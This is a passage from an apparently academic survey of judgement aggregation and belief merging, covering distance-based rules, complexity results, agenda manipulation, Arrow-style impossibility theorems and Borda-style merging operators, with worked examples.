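Full and Output give different results for the nine judges. A fifth vote for r would make the majority consistent, and Output gets it by changing one answer of one judge. Full has to change two answers to get it, because a judge who accepts r must also accept p and q. Full can also change two answers by making the two judges who accept only q reject it. Then q loses its majority, and the group accepts only p. Full therefore does not decide between accepting all three propositions and accepting only p. Requiring each judge's answers to stay consistent makes sense if the changed answers are meant to be opinions that someone could hold. There is less reason to require it if the aim is to correct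 errors in recording the votes.

All four methods work with any distance, so they include some older procedures as special cases. If Endpoint counts a difference on p as 4, on q as 2 and on r as 1, it is the premise-based procedure, and the closest permitted set to the majority's is 111, at distance 1. If r counts as 4, p as 2 and q as 1, the closest set is 100, and the defendant goes free. The verdict changes because the weights determine the order in which the group settles the questions.

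### Where the rules disagree

For the nine judges, the summed distance and the ranked-agenda rule both find the defendant liable, but the two can disagree. In an example from Lang and colleagues, which also has a fifth proposition that makes no difference here, seventeen people judge four propositions:

| Voters | p and r | p and s | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | yes | yes | yes | yes |
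| Four | yes | yes | no | no |
| Seven | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 10 to 7 | yes, 10 to 7 | yes, 13 to 4 | no, 11 to 6 |

The majority judgements are inconsistent because the first three imply the fourth proposition, which the majority rejects. The ranked-agenda rule accepts q and then rejects "p and q". Together these judgements make p false, so the rule must also reject the first two propositions. Minimising the summed distance instead means accepting all four propositions, which overrules 11 people to satisfy 6, a net loss of 5 votes. The ranked-agenda result has a net loss of 3 votes on each of the first two propositions, or 6 in total. The ranked-agenda rule never overrules a strong majority to preserve weaker ones, however many there are.

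The ranked-agenda rule, however, is not affected when the agenda contains the same question twice. If the nine judges also vote on the equivalent question of damages, finding the defendant liable means dropping two majority views, while each of the two sets with only one true premise drops one. The rule that drops the fewest views therefore no longer finds the defendant liable. Liability still has the smaller summed distance, 15 against 16, but two more propositions equivalent to r would reverse that result. The ranked-agenda rule still finds the defendant liable because it settles p and q before it reaches any of these propositions.

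The rules also differ in how they treat unanimous judgements. Lang and colleagues give an example in which three judges all accept p and vote on three conditionals of the form "if p, then x or y", each with its own x and y. The first judge accepts the conditionals because she thinks only the x's are true, and the second because he thinks only the y's are true. The third thinks every x and y is false and rejects the conditionals. The majority accepts p and all three conditionals but rejects every x and every y.

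Rejecting p is enough to restore consistency, because "if p, then x or y" is automatically true when p is false. Keeping p requires at least one other change for each rule. The method that drops the fewest majority views therefore rejects p, even though every judge accepts it. The summed-distance method gives a tie, because rejecting p loses 3 votes and keeping it loses 1 vote for each of the three rules. With a fourth such rule, this method would reject p too. The ranked-agenda rule always keeps unanimous judgements, because it accepts them first and they cannot contradict one another when each judge holds all of them. Removing judges also leaves unanimous judgements unanimous.

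These differences matter when a group wants a single answer. *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which eleven technicians examine a broken system with four components. They know that component 1 is faulty, or component 3 is, or components 2 and 4 both are. Three technicians blame only component 1, three blame only component 3, one blames 3 and 4, and four blame 2 and 4. For each component, a majority thinks it works, so the majority diagnosis is that nothing is broken.

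| Rule | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Fewest majority views dropped | Component 1 alone, or component 3 alone |
| Smallest summed distance | Component 3 alone |
| Ranked agenda | Component 3 alone, or components 2 and 4 |

The summed distance is 19 for component 3 alone, 20 for components 2 and 4, and 21 for component 1 alone. The most common diagnosis therefore loses by one vote.

### Kemeny's rule for rankings

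The rule that minimises the summed distance is older than judgement aggregation. John Kemeny proposed it in 1959 for combining rankings, and many authors call the general version the *Kemeny rule*. Others call it the median rule or the distance-based rule.

A ranking is a judgement set with one proposition for each pair of options, such as "A is better than B". The constraint is that the judgements form an order, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The Hamming distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently.

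Suppose four voters rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. B beats C by 7 votes to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The majorities are the same size as in the case of the nine judges, and again any two of them are consistent but all three together are not. The summed distance to the voters' rankings is 10 for the order A, B, C, 12 for B, C, A and 14 for C, A, B, so Kemeny's rule selects A, B, C, which overrules only the narrow majority for C over A.

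The other rules also have counterparts in voting theory. The rule that drops the fewest majority views corresponds to Patrick Slater's rule, and the one that accepts the strongest majority views first corresponds to the method of *ranked pairs*.

### How hard the rules are to compute

A majority vote only requires counting, but finding the consistent judgement set with the smallest summed distance may require searching a number of sets that grows exponentially with the agenda. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, proved that this problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, as is merging with Hamming distance and sum. They proved hardness by translating the problem of finding a winner under Kemeny's rule for rankings into this one. The premise-based procedure is easy by comparison if the premises are atomic propositions and settle every other question, because it only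 takes one vote per premise and a check of which conclusions follow.

Endriss, de Haan and colleagues determined the complexity of deciding, under each of eleven rules, whether a given proposition belongs to at least one of the winning judgement sets. None of these eleven problems can be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP.

| Rule | Complete for |
|---|---|
| Smallest summed distance, fewest majority views dropped, fewest judges removed, Full | Θ₂ᵖ |
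| Ranked agenda | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Smallest sum with Duddy and Piggins's distance | Θ₃ᵖ |

Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly if it can get instant answers to problems in NP. The ranked-agenda rule, which is in this class, works down a list of propositions and needs only one consistency check for each if the order of the list is fixed. Ties make the problem harder, because propositions with equal support can go in any order, different orders can give different results, and the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of tied propositions.

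Duddy and Piggins's distance leads to a still harder problem because the distance itself is hard to compute. To check whether two judgement sets are one step apart, a program has to rule out every consistent set that might lie between them.

These results describe the worst case, and small problems can still be easy. A court with three propositions, for example, has only four judgement sets to compare. De Haan (2018), in *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation*, looked for restrictions on the language of the constraint that make the problem easy, with voting on a budget as one application. For agendas without such restrictions, Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2024), in *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, developed exact algorithms that can handle much larger problems than earlier programs could.

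### Choosing the most representative judge

Endriss and Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, avoid the full search by considering only the judgement sets that the judges submitted. Their *average-voter rule* selects the submitted set with the smallest total Hamming distance to all the judges' sets. With m propositions and n judges, this takes a number of steps proportional to mn log n. The result is always consistent because each judge's set is consistent. For the nine judges and the eleven technicians, the rule gives the same answer as the full search because in each case someone submitted the set that the full search selects.

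The average-voter rule selects a set whose summed distance to the judges' sets is at most twice the smallest possible for a consistent set. Let J be a consistent set with the smallest summed distance, and let B be the submitted set closest to J, at distance k. Every judge's set is then at least k from J. By the triangle inequality, the distance from B to any judge's set is at most k plus that set's distance from J, which is at most twice that set's distance from J. Summing over the judges, the total for B is at most twice the total for J, and the average-voter rule selects either B or a submitted set whose total is no larger.

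Endriss and Grandi prove that no rule that always selects a submitted set can guarantee a factor smaller than two. Suppose each of ten committee members wants to fund a different one of ten grant applications. The majority rejects every application, at a total distance of 10. But nobody submitted that set, and each submitted set has a total distance of 18, so the average-voter rule funds one application against the wishes of nine members. The rule is therefore not majority-preserving.

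The average-voter rule has the advantage that it never overrules a unanimous judgement, because its result is always some judge's own view. As a merging operator, it is the sum operator with the disjunction of the judges' bases added to the constraint. It satisfies Disj but can violate IC5, because an outcome that two groups both choose can lose when they join. Suppose a second committee has two members who want to fund only the first application and one who wants to fund none. It chooses to fund the first application, which is also among the ten tied results of the first committee. If the two committees vote together, funding the first application has a total distance of 19 and funding nothing has 12. Funding nothing therefore wins, though it was not an option in the first committee because no member had submitted it. Endriss and Grandi prove that this cannot happen if the same judgement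 sets occur in both groups.

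## Merging beliefs first or collecting judgements first

Voting rules start from people's answers to a fixed list of questions, while merging needs no list and starts from everything each source believes. The difference matters when sources have relevant beliefs that no question covers, or have no view on some questions. It didn't matter for the three judges, because each had answered every question, so Pigozzi could treat their answers as complete bases.

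Everaere and colleagues point out that adding a belief to one base can completely change the merged result, and that adding a question to the agenda can completely change a group's judgements. Comparing the two methods on the same case requires a way to work out how each source would answer a question, given its beliefs.

### From beliefs to answers

A source that believes a and b would presumably answer yes to "a?" and no to "not-b?". A source that believes only a has no view on "a and b", so it would answer "undetermined". Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2015), in *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, set out to prove that this is the only reasonable policy. They assume that logically equivalent bases give the same answers, that logically equivalent questions receive the same answers, and that a source whose only belief is φ answers yes to φ. They then add two conditions:

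- A source that answers yes to φ answers no to not-φ.
- A source that answers yes to φ still does so if it gains further beliefs consistent with its own.

By the theorem, a source must then answer yes if its base implies φ, no if its base implies not-φ, and "undetermined" otherwise. Suppose a source answered yes to φ although its base did not imply φ. It could then consistently add not-φ to its base, and by the second condition it would still answer yes to φ. But it would also answer yes to not-φ, which it now believes, and this violates the first condition.

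The proof also assumes that answering no to φ means answering yes to not-φ. The paper requires this of judgement sets but does not list it among the conditions. Without this requirement, a source could answer no to everything its base does not imply and still meet every listed condition.

### Three questions or four

A group can merge the bases and read the answers off the merged base, or it can ask each source the questions and aggregate the answers. An example from Everaere and colleagues, retold here as a story about a meeting, shows how much the results can differ. Four witnesses each have a different complete view of whether Ann and Bob came.

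| Question | Witness 1: neither came | Witness 2: only Bob | Witness 3: only Ann | Witness 4: both | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did neither come? | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Did only Bob come? | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Did only Ann come? | no | no | yes | no | no |

The majority's answers are consistent, and together they imply that both came. Any majority-preserving rule has to accept this, although three of the four witnesses think it false. (Everaere and colleagues write that every agent rejects it, but their own table shows that the fourth accepts it.)

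Adding the question "Did both come?" changes the outcome, even though each witness's other answers already settle it. Like the other questions, it gets one yes and three noes, so the majority answers now reject all four possibilities and are inconsistent. The four accounts have equal support, so a rule that treats all witnesses equally and all questions equally gives no basis for preferring any of them.

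If the group merges first, using Hamming distance and sum, every state has a total distance of 4. The merged base therefore allows all four states, so the answer to each question is "undetermined", with or without the extra question.

Asking first therefore gives power to whoever draws up the list. A chair who wants one of the four accounts to win only has to leave it off. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, looked for procedures that resist this. The two central conditions are independence and respect for any consensus among the group's members, even one that is only implicit in their answers. The three employees had an implicit consensus if the agenda listed only the three conditions for the pay sacrifice, because each employee's answers implied that the sacrifice was not worth making. Dietrich proved that for almost all agendas the two conditions together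 imply dictatorship.

Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, propose a weaker requirement. If an agenda consists of several logically unrelated parts, aggregating each part separately must give the same result as aggregating them together. Minimising the summed Hamming distance meets this requirement, because the total for the whole agenda is the sum of the totals for its parts. The average-voter rule fails it. If three judges each reject a different one of three unrelated propositions, each proposition passes by two votes to one when aggregated separately, but when they are aggregated together the rule has to return one judge's answers and so reject one of them. Separability stops a chair from influencing a decision by adding unrelated business, but it does not help with the fourth question about the meeting, which is related to the other three.

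Merging first takes away the power to choose the questions, but somebody still has to choose the atomic propositions. In the contract case, Hamming distance gave a different verdict when liability was not an atomic proposition.

### Knowledge that no answer reveals

Collecting judgements first can also lose information. In another example from Everaere and colleagues, two sources believe "p or q" and a third believes "p or not-q". For instance, two doctors might conclude from a patient's symptoms that the patient has disease p or disease q, while a third knows only that nobody gets q without p. If the only question is whether the patient has p, all three answer "undetermined", and so does the group. But the three bases are jointly consistent and together imply p. By IC2, every IC merging operator returns their conjunction, so a group that merges first concludes that the patient has p.

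Adding "p or q" and "p or not-q" to the agenda would solve the problem if the rule ignored abstentions, because each proposition would have support and no opposition. But whoever drew up the agenda would need to know in advance which pieces of knowledge could be combined. Merging doesn't require this, but it does require every source to state all its relevant beliefs, which is a lot to ask of a committee member.

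### When the two routes contradict each other

In the cases so far, one route gives an answer and the other gives none. Everaere and colleagues prove that the two routes can also give opposite answers, even when the merging operator satisfies all the IC postulates and the aggregation rule meets standard conditions.

Suppose two analysts predict that two shares will both rise, and a third predicts that both will fall. All three agree that the shares will move together, so any rule that respects unanimity will conclude the same. Merging with Hamming distance and the sum of squares gives a score of 4 if both rise, 8 if both fall and 3 if only one rises. The lowest score wins, so the merged base implies that the shares will move in opposite directions. Gmax gives the same result. An operator that satisfies Disj avoids this contradiction because it keeps every formula that follows from all the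 bases.

The next contradiction can occur even when Disj holds. Suppose a fifth witness to the meeting agrees with the second that only Bob came. If the agenda contains just the question "Did only Bob come?", two witnesses answer yes and three answer no, so every majority-preserving rule returns no. Merging returns yes, because the first four witnesses hold each possible view once and the fifth breaks the tie. Everaere and colleagues prove that this happens with every strictly increasing combining function and every *normal* distance, meaning one that never shrinks when two states differ on more propositions. Hamming and drastic distance are both normal.

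Both answers can be defended in this case. Suppose all four states were initially equally likely, and each witness is right about each person with probability 0.7, independently. "Only Bob came" is then the most likely of the four accounts, with probability 0.49. Merging returns this account, while the majority is right that it is more likely false than true. A group that needs a single account to act on has a reason to merge, and a group that will act only if this account is probably true has a reason to vote on it directly.

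### Putting every state on the agenda

In *Propositional Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis describe judgement aggregation as working from partial information, so a fair comparison with merging needs every interpretation on the agenda. A source's answers then reveal its whole base, apart from its wording, because the base's models are exactly the interpretations to which the source does not answer "no". The witness who thinks exactly one person came answers "undetermined" to "only Ann" and "only Bob", and "no" to "both" and "neither".

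With such a *complete agenda*, Everaere and colleagues show that each merging operator corresponds to exactly one aggregation rule that gives the same results, and the reverse. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they construct the rule by recovering the bases from the answers and merging them. It does not mean that any reasonable rule agrees with any reasonable operator. Nor is it a practical way to run a vote, since 20 atomic propositions would require more than a million questions. The result is useful because it translates the postulates of one theory into the conditions of the other:

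| Postulate for merging | Matching condition on the aggregation rule |
|---|---|
| IC0 | None needed, since there is no constraint |
| IC1 | *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every consistent profile |
| IC2 | *Consensuality*: if there are states that no source rejects, the group accepts exactly these |
| IC3 | *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which judgement set |
| IC4 | No match found |
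| IC5 | *Weak consistency*: what two groups both accept, they accept when joined |
| IC6 | *Consistency*: if two groups accept something in common, the joint group accepts only what both accept |

Consensuality makes sense only because complete states exclude one another. Suppose that, on an ordinary agenda, three people all accept a and two of them accept b. Consensuality would require the group to reject b because not everyone accepts it, whereas majority preservation requires the group to accept it.

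Everaere and colleagues note that neutrality, which requires equal treatment of questions, is not enough to guarantee IC4. For example, the rule that selects the state matching the most answers from the sources is neutral but violates IC4. Suppose one witness says that neither Ann nor Bob came, and another says that exactly one of them did. Each witness answers one question per state, about whether that state is the true one. "Neither" matches five of the eight answers, while "only Ann" and "only Bob" match four each. The rule favours the first witness merely for being more specific, because an "undetermined" answer matches nothing. IC4 forbids this kind of preference for one of two sources.

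The comparison leaves out IC7 and IC8, which concern changes in the constraint. Everaere and colleagues think these two postulates mark the deepest difference between the theories. In merging, the ranking of states does not depend on the constraint, whereas in judgement aggregation the agenda helps determine what counts as close. The counterpart of IC7 would require a proposition accepted on a long agenda to stay accepted on a shorter one. The example of the five witnesses shows why this requirement is too strong. If the agenda lists all four accounts, "only Bob came" has the most support and is the obvious choice, but if it is the only item, the majority rejects it.

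### Learning before or after aggregating

A similar question of order arises when a group receives new information. The members can revise their own judgements and then aggregate them, or the group can aggregate first and then revise its collective judgement. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, call an aggregation rule *dynamically rational* relative to a method of revision if both orders always give the same result. If the results differ, anyone who controls when the information arrives can influence the outcome.

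In the example, three people each accept or reject p, q and the conditional "if p were true, q would be true". Rejecting the conditional is consistent with any view on p and q, so the only inconsistent combination is to accept p and the conditional but reject q. The group then learns that p is true. Each person changes as few answers as possible, and would rather change their answer on q than on the conditional.

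| | Before: p, conditional, q | After learning p |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | no, no, yes | yes, no, yes |
| Person 2 | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Person 3 | no, no, no | yes, no, no |
| Majority | no, no, no | yes, no, **yes** |

If the members revise first, the majority accepts q. If the group aggregates first, it rejects p, the conditional and q, and learning p changes only its judgement on p, so it still rejects q. The results differ because the second person accepts the conditional and so must accept q on learning p. The group rejects the conditional, so it cannot draw this inference.

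Dietrich and List prove that the problem is general. Their theorem applies to any agenda containing a set of three or more propositions that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed, such as p, q and not-r in the contract case. It assumes that people accept what they learn, change nothing if they already accepted it, and keep their judgements complete and consistent. Any dynamically rational rule that satisfies universal domain, monotonicity and systematicity must then be an oligarchy or return the same result whatever the votes.

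The theorem does not require the group's judgements to be consistent. Dropping any one of its conditions makes dynamic rationality possible, but mostly through contrived rules. One exception is majority voting when everyone's judgements fit a common left-to-right order in a suitable way, because the majority's judgements then always match those of some member in the middle.

The more practical solution is to give up systematicity and combine the premise-based procedure with a matching method of revision, in which anyone who learns something revises their judgements on the premises and derives the conclusions again. In the example, with p and the conditional as premises, both orders accept p, reject the conditional and leave q open. The drawback is that people who learn a conclusion need not end up accepting it. Judges who discover that the defendant is liable could go on denying it, because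 their judgements on the premises have not changed.

Merging violates systematicity, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the order can still matter. In the example of the bulb and two switches, Hamming distance with sum gave a weaker result if the sources adjusted their reports to the lit bulb before merging. Sum with the drastic distance gives the same result in both orders there, but not always. Suppose two sources are certain of one state, a third is certain of another, and the first state turns out to be impossible. If the sources revise first by the drastic distance, two of them believe only the new information, so the merged result is the third source's state. If they merge first, the result is the first state, and revising it leaves the group believing only the new information.

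The same question was studied earlier for probabilities. Dietrich and List report that ordinary averaging of people's probabilities does not commute with updating on evidence, while geometric averaging does. Failing to commute may not always be a fault, and *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) studies weaker versions of the requirement. Suppose one doctor thought a positive test 90 per cent likely and a sign of mild illness, while another thought it 10 per cent likely and a sign of severe illness. If the test is positive and the doctors update before averaging, the average chance of mild illness is 50 per cent. If they average first, it is 90 per cent, because the doctor who expected the positive result now counts for more. That seems reasonable if the better prediction reflects better knowledge. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) considers groups whose members share the same probabilities for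 some propositions. If the doctors had agreed on how likely a positive test was, neither would have predicted it better, and both orders would give the same average.

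## Arrow's theorem and merging

The impossibility theorems of judgement aggregation follow the pattern of an older theorem about rankings, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The problem behind it is the *Condorcet cycle*. In an example from Chopra, Ghose and Meyer (2006), in *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*, three people rank three candidates for a job, best first:

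- Alice: Primus, Secunda, Tertius
- Brian: Secunda, Tertius, Primus
- Cait: Tertius, Primus, Secunda

Two of the three prefer Primus to Secunda, two prefer Secunda to Tertius, and two prefer Tertius to Primus, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If they first vote on Primus against Secunda and then on the winner against Tertius, Tertius gets the job. If they start with Primus against Tertius, Secunda gets it.

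Arrow asked whether any other rule avoids such trouble. A rule takes each voter's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and returns a ranking for the group. Suppose there are at least three options and the rule meets three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings.
- **Pareto:** if every voter prefers x to y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y.

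Arrow proved that the rule must then be a dictatorship, meaning that whenever one particular voter prefers x to y, so does the group.

### How the nine postulates avoid the theorem

By the representation theorem, an operator that satisfies IC0 to IC8 assigns every profile a ranking of the interpretations, just as Arrow's rules rank options. Pareto follows from IC5 and IC6. IC3 excludes a dictator because it makes the result independent of which source holds which base. Yet sum, Gmax and many other operators satisfy all nine postulates.

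They can do so because none of the nine requires independence. IC7 and IC8 look similar, since they keep the ranking of two states the same when the constraint excludes others, but they concern a single profile. Independence compares different profiles. Suppose two flatmates want some of broadband, television and a landline, but the only provider sells all three together or nothing:

| | Flatmate 1 wants | Flatmate 2 wants | Total distance to nothing | Total distance to all three |
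|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Nothing | Broadband and television | 0 + 2 = **2** | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Second case | Broadband | All three | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 0 = **2** |

In both cases flatmate 1 is closer to buying nothing and flatmate 2 is closer to buying all three, so independence requires the same decision. Sum with Hamming distance selects buying nothing in the first case and buying all three in the second. This is sensible because flatmate 2 has the weaker preference in the first case and flatmate 1 in the second. A rule that uses only rankings cannot take the strength of preferences into account.

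Merging also differs from voting in that the sources do not submit full rankings. A base separates the acceptable interpretations from the rest but does not rank the rest. The operator's distance supplies the ranking, and many rankings never arise. With Hamming distance, for example, no base puts 00 ahead of 11 and 11 ahead of 01. Since 00 and 01 differ on one atomic proposition, their distances to any base differ by at most 1, so the distance from 11 cannot fall strictly between them.

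The drastic distance restricts the rankings most, because it gives each source only two levels. Sum with this distance ranks one state above another when more sources accept the first and reject the second than the reverse. This comparison uses only the sources' rankings of the two states, so independence holds. The state that satisfies more sources always ranks higher, so no cycle can occur. This operator therefore meets all nine IC postulates, Pareto and independence without a dictator. It avoids Arrow's theorem only because the sources' rankings are so restricted.

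### Ranks on a common scale

Chopra and colleagues let each source submit an *epistemic state*, which contains more information than a base. It ranks every interpretation with a whole number from 0 to a worst rank agreed by all sources, and interpretations with lower ranks are more plausible. The source believes whatever is true in all its lowest-ranked interpretations. Merging combines the sources' epistemic states into a new one, for example by adding each interpretation's ranks or taking the largest.

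Both methods satisfy conditions modelled on Arrow's. They give a result for every combination of epistemic states, satisfy Pareto, and exclude a dictator because the order of the sources makes no difference. Chopra and colleagues replace independence with the condition that the group's rank for a state depends only on the ranks the sources give to that state.

An example from Chopra and colleagues shows that merging by the largest rank violates independence in its original form. In the first profile, the two sources give state v the ranks 0 and 2, and they give state w the ranks 1 and 1. The largest ranks are 2 and 1, so w wins. In the second profile, v has ranks 1 and 1, and w has 2 and 0, so v wins. The winner changes even though the first source prefers v and the second prefers w in both profiles. Chopra and colleagues argue that the original condition is stronger than the intuition behind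 it, because the method computes the merged rank of v without using any other state.

The common scale makes this possible. Suppose each source had its own scale, so that shifting or stretching its numbers did not change their meaning. Shifting and stretching can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order, so we could learn from a source's numbers for v and w only which of the two it prefers, or that they tie. The new condition would then be equivalent to the old one, and Arrow's theorem would apply again. Chopra and colleagues do not present their result as an objection to Arrow in voting, and they cite Amartya Sen's observation that Arrow's result fails once we can compare different people's utilities.

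They also point out that a common scale can be hard to obtain. If one source uses the ranks 0 and 1 and another uses 0, 1 and 2, the two might agree on a scale from 0 to 5. The second source's middle rank must then become 2 or 3, but the source may have no information that favours either.

### The impossibility theorem for epistemic states

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, show that Arrow's conflict returns if independence keeps its original form. They change the IC framework in three ways. They replace bases with epistemic states, which can be rankings of the interpretations, numerical ranks or certain sets of conditionals, as long as each state determines a base. They define profiles as lists that record which agent holds which state, because multi-sets would exclude dictators from the start. They also add postulates that express Arrow's conditions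 in logical form.

The basic postulates correspond to IC0, IC7, IC8 and a weaker version of IC3 that lets the order of the agents matter. IC1 needs no counterpart, since every epistemic state has consistent beliefs. Each profile then has a ranking, as in the representation theorem.

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez drop IC4. In their example, Anne ranks four routes 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst. Bob likes route 4 best and the other three equally. Route 1 is a natural choice, because it is Anne's favourite and Bob likes it as much as routes 2 and 3. But IC4 depends only on each person's favourite, and it requires the result to include either both routes 1 and 4 or neither.

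In terms of rankings, the new conditions are:

- **Standard domain:** for any three interpretations and any way of ranking them, each agent can have an epistemic state that ranks them that way.
- **Pareto:** if every agent ranks one interpretation above another, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of two interpretations depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- **Dictator:** in every group there is an agent such that, under every constraint, the merged beliefs imply what that agent alone would believe under the constraint.

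By the theorem, every operator that satisfies the basic postulates, standard domain, Pareto and independence has a dictator when there are at least two atomic propositions. The dictator is weak, because the other agents may still decide between states that the dictator ranks equally.

The proof involves finding the smallest decisive coalition, where a coalition is *decisive* if the group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members do. The first step is to show that a coalition that prevails on one pair of states against everyone else is decisive for all pairs. Suppose the coalition prevails with x over y, its members rank x above y and y above z, and everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The group ranks x above y because the coalition prevails, and y above z by Pareto, so it ranks x above z. The others may rank x and z in any order, so by independence the group ranks x above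 z whenever the coalition's members do. Similar steps extend this to every pair.

By Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Take a smallest decisive coalition, and suppose it has more than one member. Choose one member, i, and give the agents a Condorcet cycle, which standard domain allows:

| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| i | x, y, z |
| The rest of the coalition | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

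The whole coalition ranks y above z, so the group does too. Only the coalition's members other than i rank y above x. If the group did too, they would be decisive without i, but no smaller coalition is decisive. The group therefore ranks x at least as high as y, and so above z. But only i ranks x above z, so i alone is decisive, which is also impossible. The smallest decisive coalition must therefore have a single member, who is the dictator.

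Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez test several operators on rankings:

| Operator | Standard domain | Pareto | Independence | Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the positions | yes | yes | no | no |
| Largest position | yes | yes | no | no |
| The last agent's ranking | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The last agent's ranking, with ties broken by a fixed order | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The last agent's ranking, with ties broken by sum | yes | yes | no | yes |

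The first two rows show why this theorem does not contradict Chopra and colleagues, whose operators also violate independence in its original form. The last two rows show that an operator can have a dictator without meeting all the theorem's conditions.

Each dictatorial operator in the table violates a counterpart of IC2, IC5 or IC6. For example, if two agents accept only 00 and the last accepts both 00 and 01, an operator that follows the last agent's ranking keeps 01, which violates IC2. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez conjecture that some dictatorial operator satisfies all their counterparts of the IC postulates. One such operator follows the first agent's ranking, breaks ties by the second agent's, then by the third's, and so on. IC2, IC5 and IC6 therefore do not rule out dictatorial operators, but the full version of IC3 does.

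Plain bases over two atomic propositions cannot meet standard domain if each base's models tie for first place in its ranking. There are 36 patterns in which one of three interpretations, chosen from the four, comes first and the other two are either tied or in order. A base with one model can produce at most four of these patterns, a base with two models at most two, and a larger base none. There are four bases with one model and six with two, so together they produce at most 28 of the 36 patterns.

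Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez expect the same result for larger vocabularies, but it fails with three atomic propositions. If we sort the interpretations outside each of the 255 bases into three levels at random, the chance that at least one pattern is missing is about one in four thousand, so some assignment produces every pattern. Hamming distance still cannot produce them all, for the reason given above.

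The conflict also arises outside rankings of interpretations. *Graph Aggregation*, by Endriss and Grandi, treats a ranking as a graph with an arrow from one state to another if the first is at least as plausible as the second. It generalises Arrow's theorem to many kinds of graph, including the plausibility orders used in merging. Under slightly weaker assumptions, the only rules that satisfy the conditions are oligarchies, as in judgement aggregation.

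### When distances are comparable

Any operator that adds or compares distances assumes that a distance of 2 means the same for every source. When sources attach weights to their formulas, Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider this assumption sensible if the sources are identical sensors but unrealistic if they are reasoning agents. They suggest using voting methods when the weights are not comparable. Other researchers have developed operators that do not need the assumption, but these operators give much more cautious results.

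With plain bases, the sources supply no numbers, so the designer has to make the assumption. It is easy to justify for sensors with the same error rate, but if the rates differ, the designer has to adjust the distances. For example, one contradicted reading from a sensor with a 1% error rate is slightly stronger evidence against a state than two contradicted readings from sensors with 10% error rates.

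For people's goals, there may be no such rate to measure. In the example of the co-owners, sum selects building everything and raising the rent, which has a total distance of 5, against 6 for building only the tennis court or only the car park. If the rent increase matters to owner 3 more than twice as much as any other point, building everything has the higher total and is no longer selected. We can't tell from the four bases whether it does.

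Sum, unlike Gmax, also assumes that an increase in distance from 1 to 2 is as bad as one from 3 to 4, because it weighs one source's loss against another's gain. Gmax depends only on which source is worse off, so squaring every distance leaves its result unchanged.

### Borda's rule and cancellation

A merging method can avoid comparing distances by keeping only the order in which each source ranks the interpretations. The *Borda rule*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives each option a score for its position in each voter's ranking and adds the scores. *Borda, Cancellation and Belief Merging* (Everaere, Fellah and colleagues, 2021) adapts the rule to merging. The rule uses positions instead of distances, but it still treats one step in one source's ranking as equal to one step in another's.

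There are two versions, which agree when no voter ranks options as tied. The first adds up, over all voters, the number of levels above each option, and lower totals are better. The second instead adds up the number of options each option beats minus the number that beat it, and higher totals are better. Suppose one voter ranks x first, with y and z tied behind it, and another ranks y first, x second and z third. Under the first version, x and y tie with a total of 1 each. Under the second, x scores 2 and y scores 1, so x wins.

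Both versions satisfy every IC postulate except IC4. For Anne and Bob, both select route 1, the choice that IC4 forbids. Their results can differ considerably from those of distance-based merging. In one example from Everaere and colleagues, sum with a weighted Hamming distance selects 001, counting levels selects 000 and 110, and counting comparisons selects only 110. The Borda rule does not avoid Arrow's theorem either. It violates independence because moving a third option between two others increases the gap between their scores.

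In 1974 H. P. Young showed that, when nobody has ties, the Borda rule is the only rule with four properties. One of them is *cancellation*: if, for every pair of options, as many voters prefer the first as prefer the second, then all options tie. Everaere and colleagues translate this into a condition on merging, that a base and its negation cancel out:

Δ_μ({K, not-K}) ≡ μ

Everaere and colleagues prove that sum with the drastic distance is the only IC merging operator that satisfies cancellation. Suppose an operator ranks one state ahead of another for K, although neither is a model of K. Both are models of not-K, so not-K ranks them equally. By IC6, the first state stays ahead when K and not-K are merged, so the two bases do not cancel out. Cancellation therefore allows each base only two levels, and an IC operator with two levels per base must rank states by how many bases they satisfy.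 Everaere and colleagues also prove that sum with the drastic distance is the only distance-based operator that gives the same results as its own Borda version by comparisons.

Whether a base and its negation should cancel out depends on whether a false report can be nearly right. Suppose one witness says that Ann and Bob both came to a meeting, and another says only that this is false. If the two reports cancel out, the group learns nothing. Merging by sum with Hamming distance gives the result that at least one of them came, because a state where neither came is two changes away from the first report. That result is reasonable if the first witness probably made at most one mistake, but not if the witness was at a different meeting.

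A weaker form of cancellation lets several bases together cancel one. The first Borda version satisfies it, because enough bases of the form "any state but this one" can push down the states that K favours until all states tie. An extended version of the paper by Everaere, Fellah and colleagues (2024) also uses cancellation to characterise a family of Borda-like operators.

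## Lying to influence the merged result

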